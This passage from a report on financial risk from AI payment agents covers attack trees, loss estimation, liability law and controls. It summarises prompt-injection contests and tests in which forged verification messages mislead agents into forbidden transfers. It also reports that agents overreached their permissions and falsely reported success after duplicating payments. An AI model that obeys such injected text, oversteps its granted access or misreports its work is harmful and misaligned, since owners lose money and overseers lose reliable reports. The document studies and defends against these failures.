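### Routes that the tree omits

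Schneier advises giving a finished tree to someone else to add to, possibly over several months, and admits that the analyst may still have forgotten an attack. Leaving out an attack under an OR node makes the system look safer than it is, or leaves the score unchanged if another route is already as easy. Leaving out a step under an AND node can make the system look less safe than it is, because the attack seems to require fewer steps.

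The patent suggests adding an "unknown attack" to each OR node. An analyst who has spent little time looking for attacks should assume that the unknown one is cheap or likely to succeed, and one who has searched thoroughly can assume the reverse. This at least makes the uncertainty visible, although analysts who have searched for a long time may be too confident that they have found everything.

The contents of a tree also depend heavily on how it is built. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write attack trees from the code of seven sample applications. The trees for each application contained an average of 240 steps when the work was divided into ten stages, but 87 when the same model did everything in one call. A panel of language models gave the two sets of trees similar marks for quality, 0.64 and 0.59 out of 1.

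The longer trees probably include some routes that the shorter ones miss, but you can't tell how many from the number of steps. The staged system builds a separate tree for each threat, so a weakness that contributes to two threats appears twice. Leo and colleagues also had no complete list of real attacks to compare either set of trees with.

ThreatForest also calculates the probability that an attacker reaches each step. It bases this on features such as the step's position in the tree and how closely its wording matches a known attack technique, and uses no data on how often attacks succeed. The panel accepted only 29% of the technique matches. The resulting percentage looks more precise than a Moderate rating but may be no more reliable.

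MATRA is no more complete than the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues they consult. Van hamme and colleagues point out that its structure makes gaps easier to repair. When someone discovers a new technique, the analyst can find the objectives it serves and recalculate only the outcomes that depend on those objectives.

### Steps that affect one another

Suppose an agent writes a faulty command one time in ten, and a human reviewer misses one faulty command in ten. If the two failures are independent, a faulty command gets through one time in a hundred. But the reviewer may rely on the agent's description of the command. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the description will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the reviewer could miss far more than one faulty command in ten.

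Even if the reviewer missed every faulty command, no more than one in ten of the agent's commands would be both faulty and approved. The lowest likelihood across the steps is therefore the worst case, however the steps affect one another. MATRA's rule for an AND is cautious in this respect if the analyst has rated each step correctly.

Nagaraja and Bahsi try to represent the connection between steps directly with an ordered AND, in which the attacker first gains access and then carries out the attack. They rate the attack itself as complex if at least half of the ways to gain access are complex. They call the choice to include an exact half conservative.

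In one example, an attacker has two easy ways to gain access, and the defender makes one of them harder. Because half of the ways are now complex, the exploitability score of the attack step falls from 2.84 to 1.62, which makes the system look safer. Yet the attacker can still use the other way, which is as easy as before. A more cautious rule would rate the attack by the easiest way in.

### Several moderate routes

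MATRA's rule for an OR uses the highest likelihood among the routes, so five Moderate routes still count as Moderate. This can understate the risk. If five independent routes each have a 30% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 83%.

Using the highest likelihood is reasonable for an attacker who gets only one try. It underestimates the risk from a persistent attacker, who can try all five, and from accidents. If an agent can corrupt the booking records through a faulty update, a mistaken file change or an unintended command, the chance that at least one of these happens is higher than the chance of the most common one.

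Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule, which considers only the easiest path, may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They therefore also look at each outcome's "full attack surface", the total exposure across every feasible vector. In the customer-data leak, this view shows some benefit from the sandbox, because it closes one channel even though the score stays at 9.

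The paper describes the second view in words but gives no formula, and calls it only a partial solution. An analyst could list the open vectors next to each score, which would at least distinguish an outcome with five Moderate routes from an outcome with one.

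## Estimating the loss and ranking the paths

Two paths in an attack tree can both have a High rating even though one would cost the owner $500 and the other $50,000. These ratings are often enough to decide which path to look at first, but the owner needs an estimate in money to decide how much a defence is worth.

### From labels to money

The usual estimate is the expected loss, which is the number of losses a path is likely to cause in a year multiplied by their average size. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), developed by the security specialist Jack Jones, divides frequency and size into smaller questions. For frequency, the analyst estimates how often something could start a loss and what share of those occasions end in one. If a small firm receives 20 forged invoices a year and its agent pays one in 200, the firm can expect to pay one about every ten years. The size of the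 loss includes the payment, the staff time spent on it, and any later costs such as fines or lost customers.

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Path | Losses per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a forged invoice | 0.1 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| The agent pays a genuine invoice twice | 5 | $600 | $3,000 |
| The agent runs up a cloud bill | 0.5 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

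An average can hide a loss that the firm couldn't survive. In most years the firm would lose nothing to forged invoices, but in a bad year it would lose $40,000. FAIR analysts therefore enter a range for each figure and have a computer draw from the ranges thousands of times. The result shows how likely the firm is to lose more than, say, $30,000 in a year.

### Cox's objections to risk matrices

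Many security teams instead use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood label with an impact label, much as MATRA does. Suppose the firm rates likelihood as Low for fewer than one loss in five years, High for more than two a year, and Moderate for anything between. It sets the boundaries for impact at $1,000 and $10,000. It then converts both labels to numbers, using MATRA's values of 1 to 3, and multiplies them.

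The forged invoice scores 3 (1 × 3), and so does the double payment (3 × 1). The cloud bill scores 4 (2 × 2), so it ranks first even though it has the smallest expected loss.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such errors come from the design of the matrix. Very different risks can share a cell, so a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. This problem is worst when frequent losses are small and rare ones are large, and Cox showed a matrix can then do worse than random guessing. Payment losses may well follow this pattern, because people make many small purchases and few large transfers.

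Cox also objected that the labels don't show how much a defence would save, and that two people can reasonably put the same risk in different cells. He advised people to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements behind them.

Defenders of coarse scales reply that nobody has the data to calculate the loss in dollars. If the firm might pay a forged invoice anywhere from once in three years to once in a century, the expected loss could be from about $13,300 a year down to $400. A single figure of $4,000 hides that uncertainty, while "Low likelihood, High impact" at least doesn't look precise. Van hamme and colleagues defend MATRA's three grades on similar grounds.

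This is a good argument for using labels for likelihood, but a weaker one for the size of a loss. An owner often knows the most an agent could spend, because the card has a limit or the wallet has a known balance. Even without a precise frequency, the owner can work out how often a loss would have to happen to justify a defence. If a $500-a-year check on suppliers' account details would stop the firm from paying forged invoices, it pays for itself as long as the firm would otherwise lose $40,000 at least once every 80 years on average.

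### AIVSS and the AP2 threats

The Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), an OWASP project, rates a weakness from 0 to 10. It starts with a CVSS score, the standard rating for software flaws, and adjusts it for ten traits that can make an agent more dangerous, such as autonomy, tool access and memory. Each trait is scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 to score their 48 threats to AP2. That version's formula is:

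AIVSS = (CVSS + sum of the ten traits) / 2 × threat maturity × mitigation

The scores use a threat maturity of 0.97, the value for attacks that researchers have demonstrated but not seen in real use, and a mitigation value of 1, which assumes no defences. In one threat, an attacker plants misleading information that a shopping agent reads before anyone signs a mandate. With these values, its CVSS score of 8.3 and trait total of 6.5 give an overall score of 7.2.

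The catalogue's eight most serious threats are rated High, which means a score from 7.0 to 8.9. In one, a shopping agent sends false risk information with a payment, which could let a thief with a stolen card avoid an extra identity check. In another, a payment platform fails to keep its merchants' data separate, so one merchant can obtain payment tokens that belong to another's customers. Both attacks can succeed without a forged signature.

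Eight other raters then each scored 15 threats from a sample of 25. Their ratings led to the same severity band as the original in 111 of 120 cases. One stricter measure of agreement was 0.80 out of 1, but the sample was small, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.52. The broad bands may also hide disagreements about details. Agreement among raters shows that people can apply the system consistently, but high scores may still not predict large losses.

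The scores also depend heavily on the version of the formula. In version 0.8, OWASP treats the CVSS score as a starting point and uses the agent's traits to close part of the gap between that score and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × sum of the ten traits / 10 × threat maturity) × mitigation

The table shows the results of both formulas for two threats, using the inputs that Aviv and colleagues published. The comparison is rough because version 0.8 also changes one trait and the guidance for scoring traits.

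| Threat | CVSS | Trait total | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading information before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Reuse of a mandate, single agents | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Reuse of a mandate, multiple agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

The new formula moves all three rows into the top band, so it no longer separates High from Medium. The count of exactly eight High threats therefore depends partly on the older formula.

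Neither version accounts for the amount of money at stake. OWASP warns that going from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same difference in financial loss as going from 9 to 10. It advises against averaging scores across findings and recommends treating all scores in a band as equal. Scores of 7.0 and 8.9 are then treated as equal even though 6.9 and 7.0 fall in different bands, a problem close to the one Cox raises about cells.

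In version 0.8, even a strong, tested defence reduces the score by no more than a third, because OWASP judges that no defence can remove all the risk an agent adds. But cutting a card's limit from $2,000 to $20 reduces the largest possible loss on that card by 99%. AIVSS can help a developer decide which weakness in AP2 to fix first, but a user who wants to know how much an agent could lose will learn more from the card limit.

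### What incident databases can supply

Public databases of AI incidents, such as the OECD's, can show that a loss path is possible, and a detailed entry may include which steps led to the loss and how large it was. Analysts can use such cases to add branches to an attack tree or to check whether an estimated loss is plausible.

These databases can't give a rate, because they don't count the agents in use or the transactions those agents make. Ten mistaken purchases in a month would be one in 1,000 if agents made 10,000 purchases that month, but one in a million if they made ten million. Account totals such as Muse's don't solve this, because they don't show how many purchases the agents make.

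The count of losses is incomplete too. Small losses, such as an agent ordering the wrong shoes, probably go unreported more often than large ones. The average loss in a database is therefore likely to be higher than the true average. A rise in reports may only mean that more people use agents or that journalists are more interested in them. The databases also repeat mistakes from their sources and may add their own, as the OECD's summary of the Lobstar Wilde case probably did.

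A company's own logs are more useful than a list of incidents because they include the payments that went right. If an agent has made 3,000 similar payments and a careful check finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below one in 1,000. That estimate is still too uncertain for an agent that makes a million payments a year.

### How recovery changes the ranking

The gross loss is the amount that leaves an account. The final loss is the gross loss minus refunds and other recoveries, plus the cost of obtaining them. Adding invented recovery rates to the firm's example changes the ranking of the paths.

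| Path | Expected gross loss per year | Share recovered | Expected final loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | $4,000 | 20% | $3,200 |
| Cloud bill | $2,500 | None | $2,500 |
| Double payment | $3,000 | 90% | $300 |

The double payment falls from second place to last because a regular supplier will usually return the extra money. A criminal won't, and the cloud company may not either, because it supplied what the agent ordered. Even the gross loss can be hard to measure. Lobstar Wilde's tokens, for example, were worth far more on paper than their recipient got for them.

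The payment rail strongly affects how much an owner can recover.

| Payment | Can it be reversed? | Usual way to recover the money |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Often | A refund from the seller or a dispute through the card company |
| Bank transfer | Sometimes, but rarely without help from the recipient or a bank | A request to the recipient's bank, or a claim that the transfer was unauthorised |
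| Blockchain payment | Generally not | The recipient's agreement, or in some cases a freeze by the company that issued the token |

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator, advises buyers with a problem purchase to ask the seller for a refund first (*How can I get a refund on a product or service*). If that fails, the card company can sometimes reverse the charge (a chargeback), which usually shifts the loss to the seller. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, warns that customers could use agents to automate refund fraud by repeatedly buying goods, complaining and claiming the money back.

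### Does a user "furnish" an agent with access?

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person "who was furnished the access device" by the consumer, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* quotes the same wording from the CFPB's version of the rule.

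The CFPB text defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access" that the consumer can use to start transfers, which appears to include a bank login. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, if a consumer gives a family member a card and permission to use it, and that person spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer notifies the bank.

If the same rule applies to agents, a user who hands over a bank login will bear the cost of the agent's mistakes. However, the exclusion refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could reply that the customer furnished the login to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent is only a tool, so the customer made the transfer. Either argument, if accepted, would leave the customer with the loss.

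The customer seems to have a better case when a criminal has steered the agent through planted instructions. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the access device through fraud or robbery, and here the customer never gave the criminal anything. But the criminal never obtained the login and only influenced a program that holds it. It is also unclear whether a delegated token counts as an access device, because the definition covers means of access that "may be used by the consumer" and the customer may never use the token directly.

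If a transfer does count as unauthorised, a customer who reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of finding out is generally liable for no more than $50, but that amount can rise if they report later. The customer may owe nothing if the bank failed to provide the required disclosures, under eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. These protections don't cover the firm in the invoice example, because Regulation E applies to consumer accounts, not business accounts.

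Under either reading of "furnished", a user who discovers a mistake has a strong reason to tell the bank at once that the agent is no longer allowed to make transfers. Later transfers should then fall outside the exclusion, even if the first one doesn't.

### Credit cards and the wrong purchase

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But it defines authority more broadly than Regulation E does, and counts use as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that a reasonable outsider would think the person had permission. A shop has good reason to think so when an order comes from a customer's usual account and uses their saved card.

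Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute billing errors, which include charges for goods that the customer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This protects a customer whose shoes never arrive, but it helps less when an agent orders the wrong size, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

Card networks also have their own rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* describes a later version, from October, that makes cardholders responsible for what a registered agent provider does but sets no procedure for disputes about agents. According to TinyFish, neither major network has a public dispute code specific to agents. Chargeflow and TinyFish both sell technology to online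 businesses, so their accounts are no substitute for Visa's own rules. Those rules can't remove a cardholder's rights under federal law, but they may affect disputes that the law leaves open.

Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, says, "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility."

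### Britain's different starting point

British law puts more of the burden on the payment provider than US law does. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the customer's login doesn't necessarily prove that the customer agreed to the payment. In the United States, a payment can count as authorised because the customer gave someone the login.

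The customer can still lose this protection by failing to keep the login safe, deliberately or through gross negligence. A bank might argue that giving a password to an agent is such a failure. If the customer approved a payment that went to the wrong account because the agent miscopied the number, the bank has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money but doesn't have to replace it.

British payment rules also require "active consent" at the point of sale, according to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*. The consumer group says this is the main reason fully autonomous shopping agents aren't readily available in the UK. Even so, 58% of UK online merchants believe agents have already bought from them. That figure comes from the Payments Association, an industry group whose report describes liability as "unresolved", according to TechRound.

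### What the records leave undecided

The uncertainty in both countries comes from laws written for people. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* notes that consumer finance law has long assumed that a person starts each transaction. In a dispute, lawyers will first ask whether the agent stayed within the authority the customer gave it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). That is fairly easy to answer for a purchase over a fixed limit, but harder for an instruction such as "order my regular grocery order every Sunday", which leaves the agent some discretion.

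It is also unsettled whether the company that supplies the agent is responsible for the loss. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The user didn't want them, but the shop filled a valid order and the bank made a valid payment. The agent's supplier may have been the only company able to prevent the mistake, but its terms of service may exclude liability for it.

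Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, argues in the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) that better records would help with such disputes but not settle them. In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

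AP2 supplies part of the missing connection, because its records can show what limits the user approved and what information each party received. But it "does not decide who bears the loss", Luitel writes in the same article, which Stuff also published as *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). It also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence. AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment companies as parties that might be accountable for a mistaken purchase.

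The records could still affect who bears the loss. A signed mandate that authorized the wrong goods may help the shop, but one that ruled out the purchase would help the user.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would improve the records but leave part of this gap. It would generally require agents that act for users under documented, limited authority to log their actions as they happen. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect across companies. NIST's initial work, outlined in a February draft paper, focuses on agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

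### A proposal to limit users' losses

Another approach is to agree before the task who will pay if it fails. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding payments and compensating users. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that the standard is meant to close a "guarantee gap" between safety work, which makes failures less likely, and the promise users want about what happens when one occurs.

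For a task such as writing a report, the user risks only the fee, which is held in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreement and is then released to the agent's provider. A currency exchange is riskier because the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. For this kind of task, the user can buy cover from an underwriter, a company that accepts the risk for a premium and reimburses the user for covered failures up to an agreed limit. The provider may also have to put up collateral, which it can lose if the task fails. A user who declines the cover bears the full risk.

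In the pricing model that Hua and colleagues tested, the premium is:

Premium = estimated chance of failure × money not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

The loading pays for the underwriter's costs, reserves and profit. For a $1,000 transfer with a 5% chance of failure, $200 of collateral and a 20% loading, the premium would be $48.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, which they chose for the test rather than measured.

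| | No loading | 100% loading |
|---|---|---|
| Users who chose cover | 44.6% | 12.6% |
| Reduction in users' average loss | 61% | 24% |

These reductions overstate the benefit to users because their calculated losses leave out the premiums they paid. Part of the benefit also comes from jobs that did not go ahead because the provider refused to put up collateral.

Without a loading, the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. Hua and colleagues conclude that the basic premium was too low to cover large losses. But under their formulas, an underwriter with accurate estimates would break even on average, so this deficit may have been bad luck. A loading is still sensible because an insurer needs reserves to survive a run of bad luck.

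Inaccurate estimates are much more dangerous. When the simulated underwriter missed every risk, its premiums fell to zero and 82% of users chose cover. It ended $67,483 in debt. A real underwriter in that position might be unable to pay claims. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that estimating risk is the main obstacle and call for researchers to measure how often agents fail at different tasks.

The standard also leaves a gap that would be familiar to AP2's users. An evaluator judges the result against the signed agreement, so if the user's assistant wrote the wrong amount into it, exchanging that amount would count as a success.

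Two of the paper's seven authors work at T54 Labs, the startup that publishes the standard's code, and another is affiliated with Virtuals Protocol, which runs a marketplace for agents. Both companies could gain if people trusted agents with more money. The other authors work at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia and Stanford, and anyone can inspect the code. An insurer that adopted the standard would still have to guess the failure rate, which every premium depends on.

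## What stops a path before money moves

To prevent a loss, an owner has to break the path at the agent's first wrong step, in its reach or at the conversion step. Filters work on the first step, and they can fail completely. In a small banking test in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), four of six attacked runs (three tasks, each done twice) ended in an unauthorised simulated transfer, both with and without a scanner that checked incoming text. Most other controls limit reach or conversion, so they can still help after the agent has gone wrong.

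| Control | Part of the path it breaks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Reach | Mistakes within the scope, and stronger credentials the agent finds |
| Read-only access | Conversion | Leaks, and expensive queries on metered services |
| Isolated environment | Reach | Anything the agent does through a tool outside it |
| Approved recipients | Conversion | A wrong payment to someone on the list |
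| Amount and daily limits | Conversion | Wrong payments below the limit |
| Duplicate protection | Conversion | A repeat that looks like a new payment |
| Human confirmation | Conversion | Whatever the person doesn't notice |
| Authorization check | Conversion | Anything its rules allow |

### Limits on what the agent can reach

Expiry dates help most with tokens people forget. If the PocketOS token had expired once Jer Crane finished with the web domains, the token the agent found would not have worked. Expiry gives much less protection while a token is still valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a five-minute token would have allowed it.

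Someone, possibly an agent, also has to choose a narrow scope. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee's request for read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked the attempt.

Banks prefer read-only access for outside agents, and it is popular with users too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. An agent with read-only access can still cause its owner to lose money, for instance if it summarises a forged invoice as genuine and the owner pays it.

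Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent in a sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. A payment has to leave the sandbox, so the owner must open a route for it, and the sandbox does not check whether payments sent through that route are correct. In MATRA's booking example, a sandbox left the risk of a data leak unchanged because the agent could still send email.

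### Limits on the payment itself

A list of approved recipients stops a misled agent from paying a stranger, however convincing the stranger's message is, but it also blocks legitimate first payments to new payees, such as a plumber. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested such a list on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, using two current models and 20 combinations of task and attack. No attack succeeded even without the list. With it, the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. The list had no benefit in this test, but the test used only one standard kind of attack, and a better one might have succeeded without the list.

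An owner can let a person add new recipients, but the protection then depends on that person's judgement, and a forged invoice from a "new supplier" looks much like a real one.

Amount limits reduce the size of a loss without making it less likely. They have to be high enough for the largest ordinary payment, so a firm that sometimes pays a supplier $40,000 can't use a per-payment limit to stop a forged invoice for $40,000. Setting different limits for different suppliers would help. Daily limits cap the total from repeated payments, but they reset each day. An agent with a limit of $300 a day can lose $9,000 in a month if nobody looks at the account, so the owner also needs to decide how often to check it.

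### Protection against paying twice

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied how often agents repeat an action after a network or service fault. Li deliberately caused faults in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and compared the agent's actions with a record of what each service had actually done.

When a request succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked the service's records before trying again. When the original request was delayed, they produced duplicates in 56% of runs despite checking. The agent found no record of the request and sent another, and then the original also went through. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

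A unique reference on each request prevented most duplicates. When Li made every service accept one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Payments are probably safer than these averages suggest, because the billing service accepted references from the start. On services that did, leading models attached a reference 98% of the time without being told to, and they duplicated 1.5% of the actions that had gone through despite an error message.

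Waiting longer before checking worked less well than using references. With delays that ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour for the original request got 84% of runs right and took about 50 simulated minutes per run. Using references got 92% right in under a minute.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the reference off their first attempt or made up a new one for the second. A reference also identifies only the request, so if a supplier emails the same invoice twice and the agent treats the emails as separate tasks, each payment will have its own reference and the bank will make both. The software has to compare invoice numbers to catch this. The owner can't count on the agent to mention a duplicate, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

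### Whether people read what they approve

Muse's purchase confirmations and Meta's Rule of Two both depend on people reading what they approve.

Many people admit they don't read permission requests carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 47.7% said they do, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were describing their own behavior, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

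Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. To test whether people refuse dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

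The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. A computer command is also harder to understand than a payment of $80 to a named shop. And Anthropic published the result to support a product decision, the switch to "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. These facts don't explain the drop during long sessions as easily, which matters for anyone who plans to confirm dozens of small payments a day.

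*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to household spending. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject each action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. About a third of them accepted $12 travel insurance, and about a third accepted a $25 airport lounge pass. Some may have wanted the insurance, and the money wasn't real, so not every approval was a mistake.

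Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. This gave less protection, and 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. It isn't clear why they were more lenient than the people who had to decide on every action. Yan also recruited some of this group separately, which makes the comparison less reliable.

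Forbidding the agent to spend money would have stopped this path, but that rule is hard to choose because it would also block the taxi the user asked for.

Approval can also fail because the prompt is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking.

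### Better approval screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether showing more information on the screen leads to better decisions. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
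|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Presenting that information as a statement of the consequences may have helped further, but the difference between the last two designs is small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also had an unusual advantage, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone whose agent goes wrong once in 500 purchases will be much less alert.

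The results favour asking the owner to confirm payments rarely and showing a lot of detail each time. A person who confirms two large transfers a week can reasonably take half a minute over each and compare the account number with the invoice. Checking every item in a weekly shop this carefully isn't realistic, so a low spending limit is a better use of the owner's time there.

Another option is to have a second model review the agent's actions, as Anthropic's auto mode does. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also commissioned a test with 72 prompt injection scenarios, some of them involving financial fraud. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts on its three models succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded with the extra safeguards off, so there were few successful attacks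 for auto mode to prevent. Anthropic announced in October that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The APort Vault test

An authorization check applies the same rules to the hundredth payment as to the first. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured how much difference such a check makes.

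The attacks came from a public contest that ran from March to August 2026. Contestants could win up to $6,500 for persuading a payment agent at a simulated bank to send money where its policy didn't allow. They wrote 4,371 attacks in 1,128 sessions, nearly all in one week of March. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Uchibeke ran each attack with and without a fixed check between the model and the bank's transfer tool. The check compared each requested transfer with a written policy and refused any that broke it. Each attack also had two forms, one with only the contestant's last message and one with all their messages in order. In total, 225,964 evaluations finished, each testing one attack on one model under one set of conditions.

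The contest had five levels with different policies, and each attack stayed at the level its author wrote it for.

| Level | Whom the agent could pay | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 |
| 2 | Three approved recipients | $2,500 |
| 3 | One approved recipient | $500, with a daily limit |
| 4 | One approved recipient, with an audit code | $1,000 |
| 5 | Nobody | None |

Levels 2 to 4 provide the useful comparison because they allow some recipients and forbid others.

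| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Evaluations with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Payments to forbidden recipients | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some runs with the check were incomplete. Uchibeke also compared 68,970 pairs of runs with the same attack, model and form, and found 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

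The check reached zero while allowing 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested. It refused the other 187, of which 148 had a forbidden recipient, 17 had an invalid amount, 13 broke a limit and 9 lacked an audit code. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the check worked by stopping transfers after they were requested.

Forged evidence that an earlier step had verified the recipient caused most of the forbidden payments. This type of attack misled seven of the 14 models. It had no effect on the check, which used only the requested transfer and the policy, not the conversation.

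Five models made no forbidden payments even without the check. Uchibeke argues that this doesn't prove a good model is enough, because a contest with a small prize doesn't show what more determined attackers could do. That seems right, though the same caution applies to the check.

### How to read the zero

Attacks from one session tend to resemble each other, so the 69,297 evaluations amount to far fewer independent tests. Without the check, all 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels, and a single session produced 67 of them. Uchibeke therefore counts sessions rather than evaluations when estimating how high the true failure rate could be.

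If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 0.38% for 790 sessions. Without a check, money reached a forbidden recipient on at least one model in 24 of the 790 sessions, or about 3%. A fall from about 3% to below 0.38% is a fairer summary of the evidence than "140 to 0".

Even that bound applies only to attacks like those in the contest, on a system like Uchibeke's, which had one simulated bank with one transfer tool. A real agent may also have a saved card, a cloud account or a token in a forgotten file, and a check on bank transfers doesn't cover those.

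The policy was also correct. In a real firm, someone may put the wrong account on the approved list or set a limit too high, and the check will then allow payments it should block. Uchibeke acknowledges that checks fail when the policy is wrong or too broad, or when an agent can get around them.

A more basic reason to expect a zero is that the test counted the same payments the check was designed to refuse, those to recipients who weren't on the list. A check without bugs would score zero against any number of attacks. Uchibeke makes this point about Level 5, where the policy allowed no payments and none of the 20,109 evaluations with the check included a payment, but presents Levels 2 to 4 as a measured effect. The two cases seem more alike than that. The result is evidence that this software did what its policy required and that none of the contest's attacks got around it.

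Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the test, and also founded APort Technologies, which develops the check. Other people can recompute the main results from the published data and code, but an outside team would need to attack the check with its own methods to find weaknesses in it. The test included no ordinary customers, so it can't show how many legitimate payments the check would block.

### When the recipient is right and the payment is wrong

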